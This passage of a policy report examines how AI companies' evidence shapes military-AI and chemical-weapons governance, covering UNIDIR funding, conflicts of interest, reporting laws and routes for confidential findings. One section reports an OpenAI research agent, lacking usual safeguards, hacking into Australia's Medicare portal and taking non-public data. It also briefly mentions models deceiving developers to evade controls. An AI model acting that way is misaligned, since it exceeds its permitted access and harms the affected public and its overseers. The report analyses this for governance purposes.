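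Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control over a decision does not make the decision independent. A delegate who cannot check a supplier's claim about accuracy may vote freely but still rely on the supplier's assumptions. Many states think their vote protects them from such influence. In their 2025 replies to the Secretary-General, they welcomed industry but insisted that decisions "should remain the sole prerogative of states". Blanchard and Bruun see clear advantages in involving industry, but they want states to have "informed authority", which includes setting the terms on which companies take part.

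### How far do states depend on company experts?

SIPRI (2020) warned that states might not be able to gather enough technical expertise in time to keep up with military AI. Many still seem unable to. Most of the officials who wanted full control of maintenance in UNIDIR's buying exercise admitted they lacked the staff for it, and the OPCW's working group on AI advised the organisation to hire data scientists.

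UNIDIR's technology programme is small. In 2025 it had 20.5 positions for AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing combined, according to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). The job titles are researcher, coordinator and manager roles. Some of the researchers may have technical training, but none of the listed posts is for testing AI models.

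Other parts of government know more than the diplomats do. The UK AI Security Institute can check a developer's assumptions about its model by testing it, and a SIPRI report on military procurement (2026) lists testing and accepting suppliers' products among a buyer's normal tasks. In countries with such institutions, this knowledge may never reach the diplomats. States with neither a testing institute nor a capable procurement office depend on companies the most.

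*Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026), published on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), questions whether firms can turn the law of war into technical requirements or test standards. Firms' websites and job advertisements rarely mention such expertise. A website is weak evidence of whom a company employs, but the possible gap matters when choosing witnesses. An engineer can say how often software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but a legal expert is needed to judge whether that error rate is lawful in a crowded town.

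### Who speaks and what goes unheard

The military AI industry includes old arms manufacturers, newer defence firms, large technology companies and the developers of general-purpose models. In June 2026 the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the campaign group Privacy International profiled 17 of the biggest suppliers. PAX's *When algorithms go to war* lists them:

- four hardware companies: AMD, Cisco, IBM and Nvidia
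- six technology giants: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX
- two newer defence firms: Anduril and Palantir
- the five largest arms producers: BAE Systems, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX

Microsoft is the only large company that appears in the annex to the Secretary-General's 2025 report or on the list of speakers for the Geneva exchanges in June 2026. The other two companies on the Geneva list, HAVELSAN and ideaForge, are much smaller. None of the five largest arms producers was scheduled to speak, nor was either of the two firms best known for AI-based targeting and autonomous drones.

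Absence from a UN list does not prove that a company avoids questions. Palantir and OpenAI, which are both missing from the list, took part in a SIPRI workshop in February 2025 on bias in military AI and the law of war. They may prefer a closed workshop like this one, but their attendance does not make any figures public.

Because so few companies give evidence, one company's business can shape the list of risks. Microsoft, which sells cloud services and security software, gave cyberattacks a prominent place in its written reply. Several states had raised the danger of relying too much on outside providers, but Microsoft, itself such a provider, did not mention it.

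In its reply to the same call for views, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2025) raised five subjects, including environmental harm, privacy, and "war profiteering and arms racing". Both WILPF and Microsoft were concerned about biased data, but Microsoft did not list environmental harm or profiteering as risks. A supplier has little reason to volunteer that its sales might contribute to an arms race.

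The largest gap in companies' evidence is about failures of their technology in use. Under the Geneva agenda, companies were asked for useful applications, and Microsoft left its review of the Israeli defence ministry's use of its technology out of its written reply. Such an omission can distort the evidence even if everything in the reply is true.

Some companies do speak about failure. At UNIDIR's first conference on AI, security and ethics, in 2025, David Sully of the British firm Advai said, "We see these systems fail all the time." Arnaud Valli of Comand AI, a French company that makes software for military commanders, said that reliability was sometimes very hard to find and reminded the audience that his company also sought profit. Global Issues' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* reports their remarks alongside those of Microsoft's Michael Karimian, who described his company's principles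 and its limits on police use of facial recognition. Sully and Valli gave delegates more to follow up, though neither is quoted giving a failure rate.

### Microsoft's money and its other roles

Microsoft has more publicly recorded roles in this field than any other company. It helps pay for UNIDIR's technology programme, founded the roundtable on AI, security and ethics with the institute, and speaks at UN meetings. It is also helping to write the framework for how companies like itself should behave.

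UNIDIR publishes what each donor gives. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) lists eight governments and Microsoft as funders of the technology programme. By July 2025 the United Kingdom was no longer on the list. The table shows what the remaining funders gave to the whole institute, with the United States for comparison. The 2024 figures come from the previous year's report (UNIDIR, 2025).

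| Donor | 2024 (US dollars) | 2025 (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,422,722 | 1,966,585 |
| Switzerland | 790,998 | 952,639 |
| Norway | 935,313 | 930,462 |
| Italy | 100,000 | 920,408 |
| Netherlands | 575,000 | 575,000 |
| South Korea | 470,000 | 453,400 |
| Microsoft | 215,000 | 250,000 |
| Czechia | 13,187 | 6,996 |
| United States (not listed as a programme funder) | 1,795,858 | 149,589 |

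Microsoft gave UNIDIR $250,000 in 2025, about 2.3 per cent of the institute's voluntary contributions that year. It was the only corporate donor and the twelfth-largest donor overall, ahead of France, the United States, Russia and China. It gave another $30,000 in the first quarter of 2026, but donors pay at different times, so that figure is little guide to the full year.

The share matters more for the programme that works on AI. UNIDIR's report does not give that programme's budget, but the programme employs just over a quarter of the staff. If spending was proportional to staff numbers, the programme cost about $3.6 million in 2025. Microsoft's gift would cover about 7 per cent of that if all the money went to the programme. The institute would notice the loss of that sum but could continue without it.

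UNIDIR describes its advice as impartial and cites the "essential autonomy" its statute gives it. It also points to its broad support, with 44 donors in 2025 from every UN regional group, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. An outside assessment quoted in an earlier UN report counted UNIDIR's credibility and independence among its unique assets, but the assessment predates the roundtable.

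Having a broad range of donors protects UNIDIR, because one study can hardly please all of them when their interests are opposed. But it protects the institute as a whole better than it protects a single programme with eight funders. Most donors also restrict how their money is spent. In 2025 they tied 44 per cent of it tightly to particular purposes and 49 per cent loosely to programmes, which left 7 per cent for UNIDIR to spend as it chose.

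Judging by the published figures, governments have more power over UNIDIR than Microsoft does. An American funding freeze in early 2025 immediately affected six staff positions. UNIDIR comes under more pressure to find private money when governments pay less, and it forecasts a deficit of $4.2 million for 2027. UNIDIR's *Funding and support* says that the institute actively seeks private donations, and in April 2026 it appealed for donors to that year's AI conference (UNIDIR, 2026).

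Microsoft may gain more influence from its presence than from its money. UNIDIR reports that its 2025 conference helped participants to "hone responses" to the Secretary-General's call for views on military AI. Karimian spoke at the conference, and Microsoft's reply was the only one from a company in the annex. This was not improper, and other groups had the same chance. But a company that is always present learns what officials worry about, and officials get used to how it describes the problem.

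UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is less transparent than the accounts. It lists Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors, but states that some others "have chosen not to be publicly listed". UNIDIR stresses that contributing implies no endorsement or binding commitment. Readers of the finished guidelines still won't be able to tell whether an unnamed contributor sells products that a lenient clause would favour.

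### Has policy drifted towards the companies?

Some outcomes resemble what companies want. Microsoft told the Secretary-General that it opposed "overly prescriptive or impractical requirements". UNIDIR's framework will be voluntary, and the REAIM texts are not binding.

States had their own reasons for all of this, and major military powers such as the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. UNIDIR cannot make law, so any framework it writes has to be voluntary. A government that wants freedom to use military AI doesn't need a company to persuade it, though it may welcome a company's arguments.

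Blanchard and Bruun themselves note that states have not yet agreed in any of these talks on what policy they want, so there is no starting position from which to measure a drift. It is therefore reasonable to warn of capture in the dialogues of 2027 and 2028, but nobody has yet proven that it has already happened.

*States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026), a law article, observes that governments often reassert their authority after private actors have gained a larger role in international bodies. This is a reason to doubt that any drift would last, but it is less reassuring for small states, which may lack the means to do so.

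UNIDIR could use the framework to test properly whether a company's interests distort its evidence. If it published each draft with the comments it received, readers could see which clauses became weaker and after whose comment.

### The critics and the case for engagement

Besides raising concerns about distorted testimony, PAX and Privacy International argue that technology and arms companies are merging into one industry, that power is concentrating in a few firms with unusually close ties to government, and that voluntary promises have failed. They want binding international rules for states and legal accountability for companies.

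Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* lists among its key findings that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines". In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. But Anthropic, which is not among the 17 firms profiled, kept its two limits on military use a year later at the risk of losing its government business. PAX says the selection of firms deliberately favours the biggest companies, so the finding describes the largest suppliers better than the industry as a whole.

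If a company can drop a public principle when the market changes, a delegate should treat its statement of principles as a description of its policy on the date of publication. Test results remain true of the version tested, even if the company later changes its policy.

Supporters of engagement point out that companies make choices nobody else can see. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, notes that firms settle much of a system's design long before an army deploys it. Afina and Paoli (2025) argue that military AI is so technical and complex that states need to work with many kinds of specialist. Gosia Loy of UNIDIR has called it "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technical community from the start.

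All four work for UNIDIR, which needs companies to take part in its projects, but the argument does not depend on that. If disarmament bodies excluded companies, they would lose Valli's admission about reliability along with the sales talk. They would also push the discussion into private meetings between suppliers and defence ministries, where no critic is present. The useful disagreement is over what companies should have to provide in return for taking part. PAX and Privacy International have reason to object to a meeting that gives suppliers a platform without asking them to disclose anything they would rather keep private.

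### Playing a risk down and playing it up

Delegates usually suspect companies of playing down risks, and they have reason to. Reassuring the public protects companies' sales and helps them avoid regulation, and a statement such as Microsoft's "no evidence" finding of May 2025 can sound stronger than it is.

A company can also gain by making a risk sound large. Advai sells testing for AI systems, so it can gain customers by convincing listeners that such systems fail all the time. Chemical.AI's demonstration of routes to nerve agents likewise advertised its software.

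Alarming evidence can also lead to rules that burden a company's rivals. If a new rule required $5 million of safety tests for every model, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue to test one model, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25 per cent. A developer that runs its models on its own servers might also present its misuse records as proof that every developer must monitor its users. Requiring such monitoring would end the release of open-weight models, which compete with that developer's models.

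People often give extra trust to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, but the same statement can also benefit the speaker. Anthropic's precautionary decision to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons goes mostly against its interest, because the accompanying safeguards also block some paying customers. But a drug company can also take the decision as a sign that the model is good at biology. The statement therefore deserves a little less trust than it would if Anthropic had nothing to gain from it.

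A company's claim can be true even when the company has a motive to make it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to describe its Astra models as extraordinarily capable at hacking, and the UK institute's tests then supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. People without a product to sell can also be wrong, as when forecasters expected far more novices to finish the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues than actually did.

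A company's evidence sometimes reflects its government's interests. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, a commentary from a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein, argues that states are now capturing AI firms, the reverse of the usual claim. Its example is the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in February 2026. The case fits only partly, since Anthropic refused the terms and won a temporary court order. Still, a supplier that watched the dispute may well slant its testimony to suit its largest customer.

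### Remedies

The easiest remedy is for companies to disclose their interests. A company that submits evidence could state which armed forces buy the product it discusses, whether it funds the body it is addressing, and which proposed rules would affect its sales. UNIDIR already names Microsoft in its publications and reports how much the company gives. It could go further by refusing anonymous contributions to the framework.

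Disclosing a conflict of interest may achieve little on its own. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. The experiment involved students rather than diplomats, but it suggests that declaring an interest helps only if someone then checks the claim.

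Rules on donors go further. SIPRI's *Policy on ethical Due Diligence on financial sponsorship* requires the institute to assess whether a gift could compromise its independence or reputation. UNIDIR says it applies revised guiding principles to private donors. Martens and Seitz (2019) reviewed how UN bodies deal with business, covering conflicts of interest, transparency and monitoring, and called for a common approach across the UN system.

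The UN High-level Committee on Management's *UN System-Wide High-level Principles on Donor Conditionality* (2025) are a step towards one, though they mainly address conditions that arise from national laws and politics. The committee endorsed them before the detailed guidance was ready.

UNIDIR could adopt a simple rule that no company may fund a project that writes guidelines for that company. States could also remove the problem by replacing company funding with their own. To replace Microsoft's 2025 contribution, each UN member would need to pay about $1,300 on average. However, UN budget policy currently favours cuts, and a general 20 per cent cut would take about $157,000 from the regular UN grant that pays for UNIDIR's director and executive officer.

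Rival experts can challenge a company on the spot. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for AI specialists from diverse fields to take a direct part in making the rules. Its title suggests that researchers have interests too, in this case protecting their field from badly drafted regulation. A competitor's engineer would know where a product is likely to be weak but would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the weakness. The best panel would combine people with different interests and give them the same data to argue over.

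The strongest evidence for outside scrutiny comes from cases where it changed a company's account. After reading Anthropic's private figures, METR showed that Anthropic's public summary had left out uncertainty about how much AI had sped up the company's research. Microsoft found support for parts of the allegations about Israeli surveillance only after journalists had published them. In both cases the outsiders had their own information or access to the company's, and a panel of experts would not automatically have either.

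In-house expertise lets officials use the information companies give them. A SIPRI essay on military procurement stresses the need for officials who can "see through industry hype", and diplomats need such experts too. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* proposes independent technical reviewers with security clearance and the authority to check whether the safeguards promised in a contract work in classified systems. These reviewers would answer to national legislators, so a disarmament body would benefit only if their governments shared the findings.

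Companies could also make it harder for themselves to pick favourable results. SIPRI has urged the major developers to be more open about how they assess risks and to make independent evaluation safer for evaluators. A disarmament body could also require companies to name their tests and measures of success before running the tests.

Evidence from medicine suggests that registering measures in advance can reduce selective reporting. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall, but researchers can't easily pick the most flattering result afterwards when everyone knows which one was supposed to count.

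## Which arrangements could carry confidential evidence to an international body?

National AI institutes, regulators and military buyers already receive evidence that AI companies do not publish. A disarmament body could try to get some of it from them, but none of them has a duty to pass it on, and most work under rules about who may see it.

### National AI institutes

The institutes see some of the most sensitive material, such as the Astra models that the UK institute tested with their safeguards off. They get it through voluntary agreements with companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both gave it access to major new models before and after release.

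Voluntary access is limited because an institute with no legal powers of its own cannot demand a result that a company wants to withhold. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US government's model reviews as currently voluntary. The administration reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory proceeds despite safety concerns.

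The US institute did not publish the full terms of those first agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether it must ask a company before briefing the OPCW on that company's results, though it probably must. An institute can publish its own findings, as the UK institute did in December 2026, but a disarmament body then learns only what the public learns. Governments could improve on this with little effort if the next agreements included a clause letting the institute give the OPCW a short conclusion about chemical tests.

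The institutes have also run joint tests through an international network, which started in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. If several institutes reached the same result, other states would find it harder to dismiss as one government's policy. China was not among the ten and might still regard the result as Western.

### Regulators in California, New York and Brussels

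California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

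A test showing that a model could help somebody make a chemical weapon is not an incident under SB 53, because nobody has been hurt. The result should instead appear in the summary of catastrophic-risk assessments that large developers must publish when they release a new model. They may redact the summary to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

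California's officials may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to foreign governments or international bodies, which the list does not include. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so UNIDIR could not use that law to request them. From 2027 the Office must publish a yearly summary with the companies' identities removed, which will be the first of this material a disarmament body can count on seeing.

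New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but the reports go to a state office. Because American states do not conduct foreign policy, a report from either state would probably have to go through the federal government to reach The Hague.

The European Union gets more information from AI companies. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Those that signed the code of practice also send the Office a report on each new model's risks. This report should include the results of tests for chemical and biological risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines.

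Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if the two sides have an arrangement to protect it. The OPCW is not a country's regulator, so it would probably need the developer's permission or a change in the law to receive this information. The Act does not cover AI systems made solely for military purposes, so the Commission has no comparable evidence to offer the autonomous weapons talks.

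### How the Medicare breach reached the Australian government

Where no law applies, the company decides whom to tell, when, and in what words. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

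OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
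| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No reporting deadline could have started before then. The company then chose to wait another 29 days before telling the agency. It may have spent that time checking what the agent had done, but a short warning would have let the agency fix the vulnerability in the meantime.

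OpenAI then wrote to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. The email's subject was a "security vulnerability", so an official who read only the subject could easily have filed it with the other tip-offs. In the email, OpenAI explained that a model had got in without a password, said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

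The government itself caused nine days of the delay. Its AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear, although its staff would have understood the significance of an agent hacking a government site without being asked to. A disarmament body further down the chain would have heard even later, if at all.

A reporting law would not necessarily have helped. The breach injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, so it probably falls outside California's definition of a reportable incident. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. To learn of similar cases, it will have to require reports of what a model did, even when nobody is harmed.

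### What military buyers can demand

An army can write its demand for evidence into a contract. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* treats the contract as a critical moment because it settles what the supplier must "deliver and prove", including test results. The requirements the army specifies beforehand also matter, since a supplier will not measure error rates in fog unless the army has asked for a system that works in fog.

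The US Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI calls for standard contract terms on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens if a system cannot be used in line with the department's ethical principles. In November 2025, Britain's defence ministry began a pilot of the AI Model Arena, which was developed with the testing firm Advai and evaluates competing models against the same benchmarks. Results from a common test are more useful than separate claims from each supplier because an official can compare them.

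Ukraine puts speed first, letting military units buy directly from an online marketplace of more than 1,000 products. Each product must reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first, but SIPRI found few details of how the review works. Ukraine has good reason to hurry because it is fighting for survival. It also learns more about how products fail in war than laboratory tests could show, but it has published little that would help others learn from those failures.

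Contract evidence goes out of date quickly. Many suppliers now sell AI as a service and update it continuously, so the system an army tested in March may not be the one it uses in June. The buyer needs a right to new test results after each major update and people who can check them, because a contractual promise of reliability is unverified until somebody tests the system.

No treaty obliges an army to share this evidence. But since the early 1990s, many states have voluntarily reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms how many tanks, aircraft and missiles they import and export. A similar report for military AI could state which kinds of system a country bought and whether it tested them independently, without revealing how well they performed. SIPRI recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test protocols, and that they bring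 procurement into international talks. The UN dialogues of 2027 and 2028 would be a suitable place to discuss it.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI might be a suitable recipient for company evidence. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so a member who works for a company or government does not formally speak for it. They write a yearly report that should inform policy without prescribing it.

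The resolution's restriction to the non-military domain plainly excludes targeting software and autonomous weapons. It less clearly excludes the risk of a civilian chatbot helping a criminal make a poison, since neither the model nor the user is military. The panel could reasonably discuss published studies of that risk as one of the risks of civilian AI. A state that opposed this could reply that chemical weapons are the OPCW's responsibility.

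A second limit, more important for confidential evidence, is that the panel synthesises existing research and has no power under the resolution to demand unpublished results. A developer that sent it a confidential finding would be relying on 40 people in many countries to keep it secret, and they could not cite it in a public report anyway. The panel is better suited to telling delegates how far they can rely on a published uplift trial.

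### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are building their own channel, which began as an American idea. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). Six days later, both governments said they would set up a channel (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

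The risks that Bessent lists overlap with those that concern disarmament bodies. According to Brown, Bessent told the news site Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups that might use AI for cyberattacks or biological threats. He thought the Chinese side had not realised how powerful its own open-weight models were. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he added in November that the two countries would share testing methods as well as alerts. Shared methods could prove more useful than the alerts, because two governments that test models the same way can compare results without exchanging the models.

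EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would justify an alert, or what the other side should do on receiving one. It cites the analyst Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent emphasised their agreement that a human should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

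The two governments could alert each other within minutes, but only about what their companies have told them. If an American developer took 83 days to notify the US government, as OpenAI took to notify the Australian government, China would wait at least that long for an alert. The channel also excludes other governments and international bodies. ABC News reports that UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, cited the proposal as a sign that worry about AI now crosses political blocs, but the two governments have not announced any plan to share alerts with UNIDIR or the OPCW.

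Nuclear safety offers a more open model. A convention agreed after the 1986 Chernobyl accident requires a country to promptly tell other states, directly or through the IAEA, if fallout from a nuclear accident may cross its borders and affect them. The country must also inform the IAEA, which passes the information to its other members. The United States and China could copy this by agreeing that an alert about a chemical or biological danger also goes to one named official at the OPCW or the UN.

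### Designs for disarmament bodies

The studies written for disarmament forums focus mostly on what states and companies should do, and much less on how confidential evidence would reach an international body. The 2025 UNIDIR study by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, which describes itself as a policy road map, proposes international, regional and national steps for states, on the grounds that they first need a common understanding of what military AI changes. Such a road map can help states decide who should meet and what to discuss, but a developer with a worrying test result has the narrower problem of knowing whom to send it to.

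The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), set up by the Dutch government, published its recommendations in *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The report argues that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start and maintain it throughout the system's life, because fast innovation, driven by private investment and military demand, often compromises safe practice. Following this advice would also help with evidence, since a company that documents its decisions as it makes them has records that outsiders can later examine.

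The Commission asked outsiders to criticize its draft in early 2025 and invited further comments that summer. The respondents it names include the Red Cross, SIPRI, a NATO investment fund and ministries from several countries, but no AI developer or arms manufacturer. Its advice to industry may still be sound, but companies are less likely to feel bound by a document when none of them is recorded as having commented on it.

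Researchers who work on civilian AI have produced more detailed schemes for sharing confidential information. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues propose a trusted coordinator for the United States. Anyone who finds that a model has a dangerous ability, whether a developer or an outside tester, would report it to the coordinator, which would judge how serious the report is and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare countermeasures. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability spreads. The OPCW could be one of these defenders, since it trains countries to respond to chemical attacks and knows which ingredients their customs officers watch for.

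Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues propose a form of tiered disclosure in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). Developers would report safety information to governments, other developers and independent experts, with different recipients seeing different amounts. They reason that developers have the most current knowledge of new risks and that officials need it to write sensible rules. Under a weapons treaty, such a scheme might give every member the conclusion and a few cleared experts the data, while keeping the conversations with the model inside the company.

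*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, adds a scale for how closely an outsider has examined a company. The lowest level is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A delegate told that a finding had passed a lowest-level audit would know roughly how far to trust it without seeing the evidence.

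The most ambitious idea is an inspection agency. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2023 that, because of the scale of the risk, the world would probably need something like the IAEA with authority to inspect the most powerful systems and require audits. They also wanted the agency to exempt less capable models, which would have suited a company with many commercial products.

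Robert Trager and colleagues prefer a less intrusive agency. In their 2023 proposal, an international organisation would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. Certified countries could refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, giving governments a reason to join. Civil aviation works in a broadly similar way, with international audits of how well governments supervise their airlines. A company's secrets would normally stay with its national regulator, but so would its test results. The international body would therefore learn whether the regulator does its job, but little about any particular model.

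The UN's advisory body on AI considered an international agency in 2024 but did not recommend creating one at that stage. Nothing since then suggests that the United States would accept one. The intermediary and the tiers don't require a treaty, and a few willing companies could try them next year.

### One finding by four routes

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on a harmless task that stands in for part of making a chemical weapon. The developer gives 100 novices the model and another 100 only a search engine. Thirty of those with the model finish the task, compared with twelve of those without it. Novices with the model are therefore 2.5 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 4.6. The model almost certainly helps, but the interval is too wide to show whether it helps modestly or a great deal.

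The totals, the model's version and the size of the trial fit on one page, and an attacker would learn very little from them. The developer also has the task instructions, every volunteer's score and the conversations, which would reveal the advice that worked. The route determines how much of this reaches the OPCW and in what form.

**Direct submission.** The developer could send the page to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague within days, but the organisation has no office responsible for receiving it, because the final recommendations left out the permanent AI unit that some members of its working group wanted. A scientific adviser would probably read the page first. The Confidentiality Annex was written mainly for information from states, so the developer would want written assurance from the Director-General that the organisation will treat the page as confidential.

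The staff could ask good questions about the trial, but they could not repeat it without access to the model. Unless the OPCW hires the data scientists its working group recommended, it would also have few people who could judge the statistics. The Director-General would then have to decide whether to tell 193 member states about a danger based only on one company's account. A cautious Director-General might wait for confirmation, and this route would no longer be fast.

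**The national authority.** In the United States, the State Department is the national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the Commerce Department handles chemical companies and houses the national AI institute. The developer informs the institute, which can read the conversations and test the model without its safeguards. The institute's chemists might confirm within a few weeks that the model's advice is sound, but repeating the trial with new volunteers would take months.

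The finding is now much stronger, but it belongs to the government. American officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they could keep their own tests secret more easily than the company's. Intelligence agencies may object to naming the model, and diplomats may worry about embarrassing a national champion. The American delegation might end up telling the OPCW only that recent models give untrained people measurable help. Friendly governments would take this seriously, but others might suspect that Washington wants an excuse for new export controls. If the administration has quarrelled with the company or the OPCW, it may send nothing.

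**An independent evaluator** could carry the evidence. The developer gives a specialist organisation access to the model and the data. The evaluator checks the statistics, has its own chemists mark a sample of the volunteers' work, and writes a full report for the company and a short one for the OPCW. The member states receive the ratio, the interval and an expert opinion from an organisation that does not sell the model.

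The usefulness of that opinion depends on the contract. As METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed, an evaluator may see the best evidence but be unable to share it with anyone. The developer and the evaluator should therefore agree before the work starts that the OPCW will receive the conclusion even if it is unflattering, and that the evaluator may state whether the omitted details would change it. Few organisations have AI expertise, chemists and secure premises, so the developer might have to wait for one to become available.

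In **a pooled anonymous report**, several developers send their results to a neutral collector, which removes the names and reports the overall picture. In aviation, pilots have reported mistakes this way since the 1970s. They report to NASA rather than to the agency that could punish them, and NASA removes their identities before sharing the reports. As a first step among AI companies, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

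Pooling can hide the result that matters most. If one developer found an uplift ratio of 2.5 and five others found no uplift, a ratio of 1, the average would be 1.25, which sounds mild. The collector should report the highest result as well as the average. But with so few frontier developers, readers may then guess whose model produced it, particularly if only one company released a new model that season. A yearly report would also arrive months after the model went on sale.

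| | Direct submission | National authority | Independent evaluator | Pooled anonymous report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail that reaches the OPCW | Whatever the company chooses to send | Often little more than a conclusion | Main figures and an expert opinion | Totals, without names or versions |
| Checkability | Poor, unless staff get access to the model | Good for the government, poor for other states | Good, if the contract allows a frank summary | Poor for any single result |
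| Secrecy | Untested for information from companies | Strong | Strong, but depends on the contract | Good for the details, weaker for the company's identity |
| Reach | OPCW staff first, members if the Director-General decides | The home government, then whoever it chooses | The company, the evaluator and named recipients | Everyone |
| Likely speed | Days | Weeks to months | One to several months | Up to a year |

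The developer could combine these arrangements. It could send the same page, marked as unconfirmed, to its government and the OPCW on the same day. The government would be less likely to forget the figures if it knew the OPCW had them too. The institute or an evaluator could confirm or correct the finding over the following weeks, and the Director-General could delay any wider announcement until then. The pooled report would still be useful a year later for showing whether other companies' models had caught up.

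The plan works only if the developer's home government tolerates it. A developer that wrote to the OPCW without first telling the US government might be penalized in its next contract negotiation. It would do better to agree on the page's format with its government and the OPCW before it has an alarming result to report. Lawyers could then clear the format under the export rules once, and the OPCW could name the official who will open the page, so the developer would already know where to send a result.
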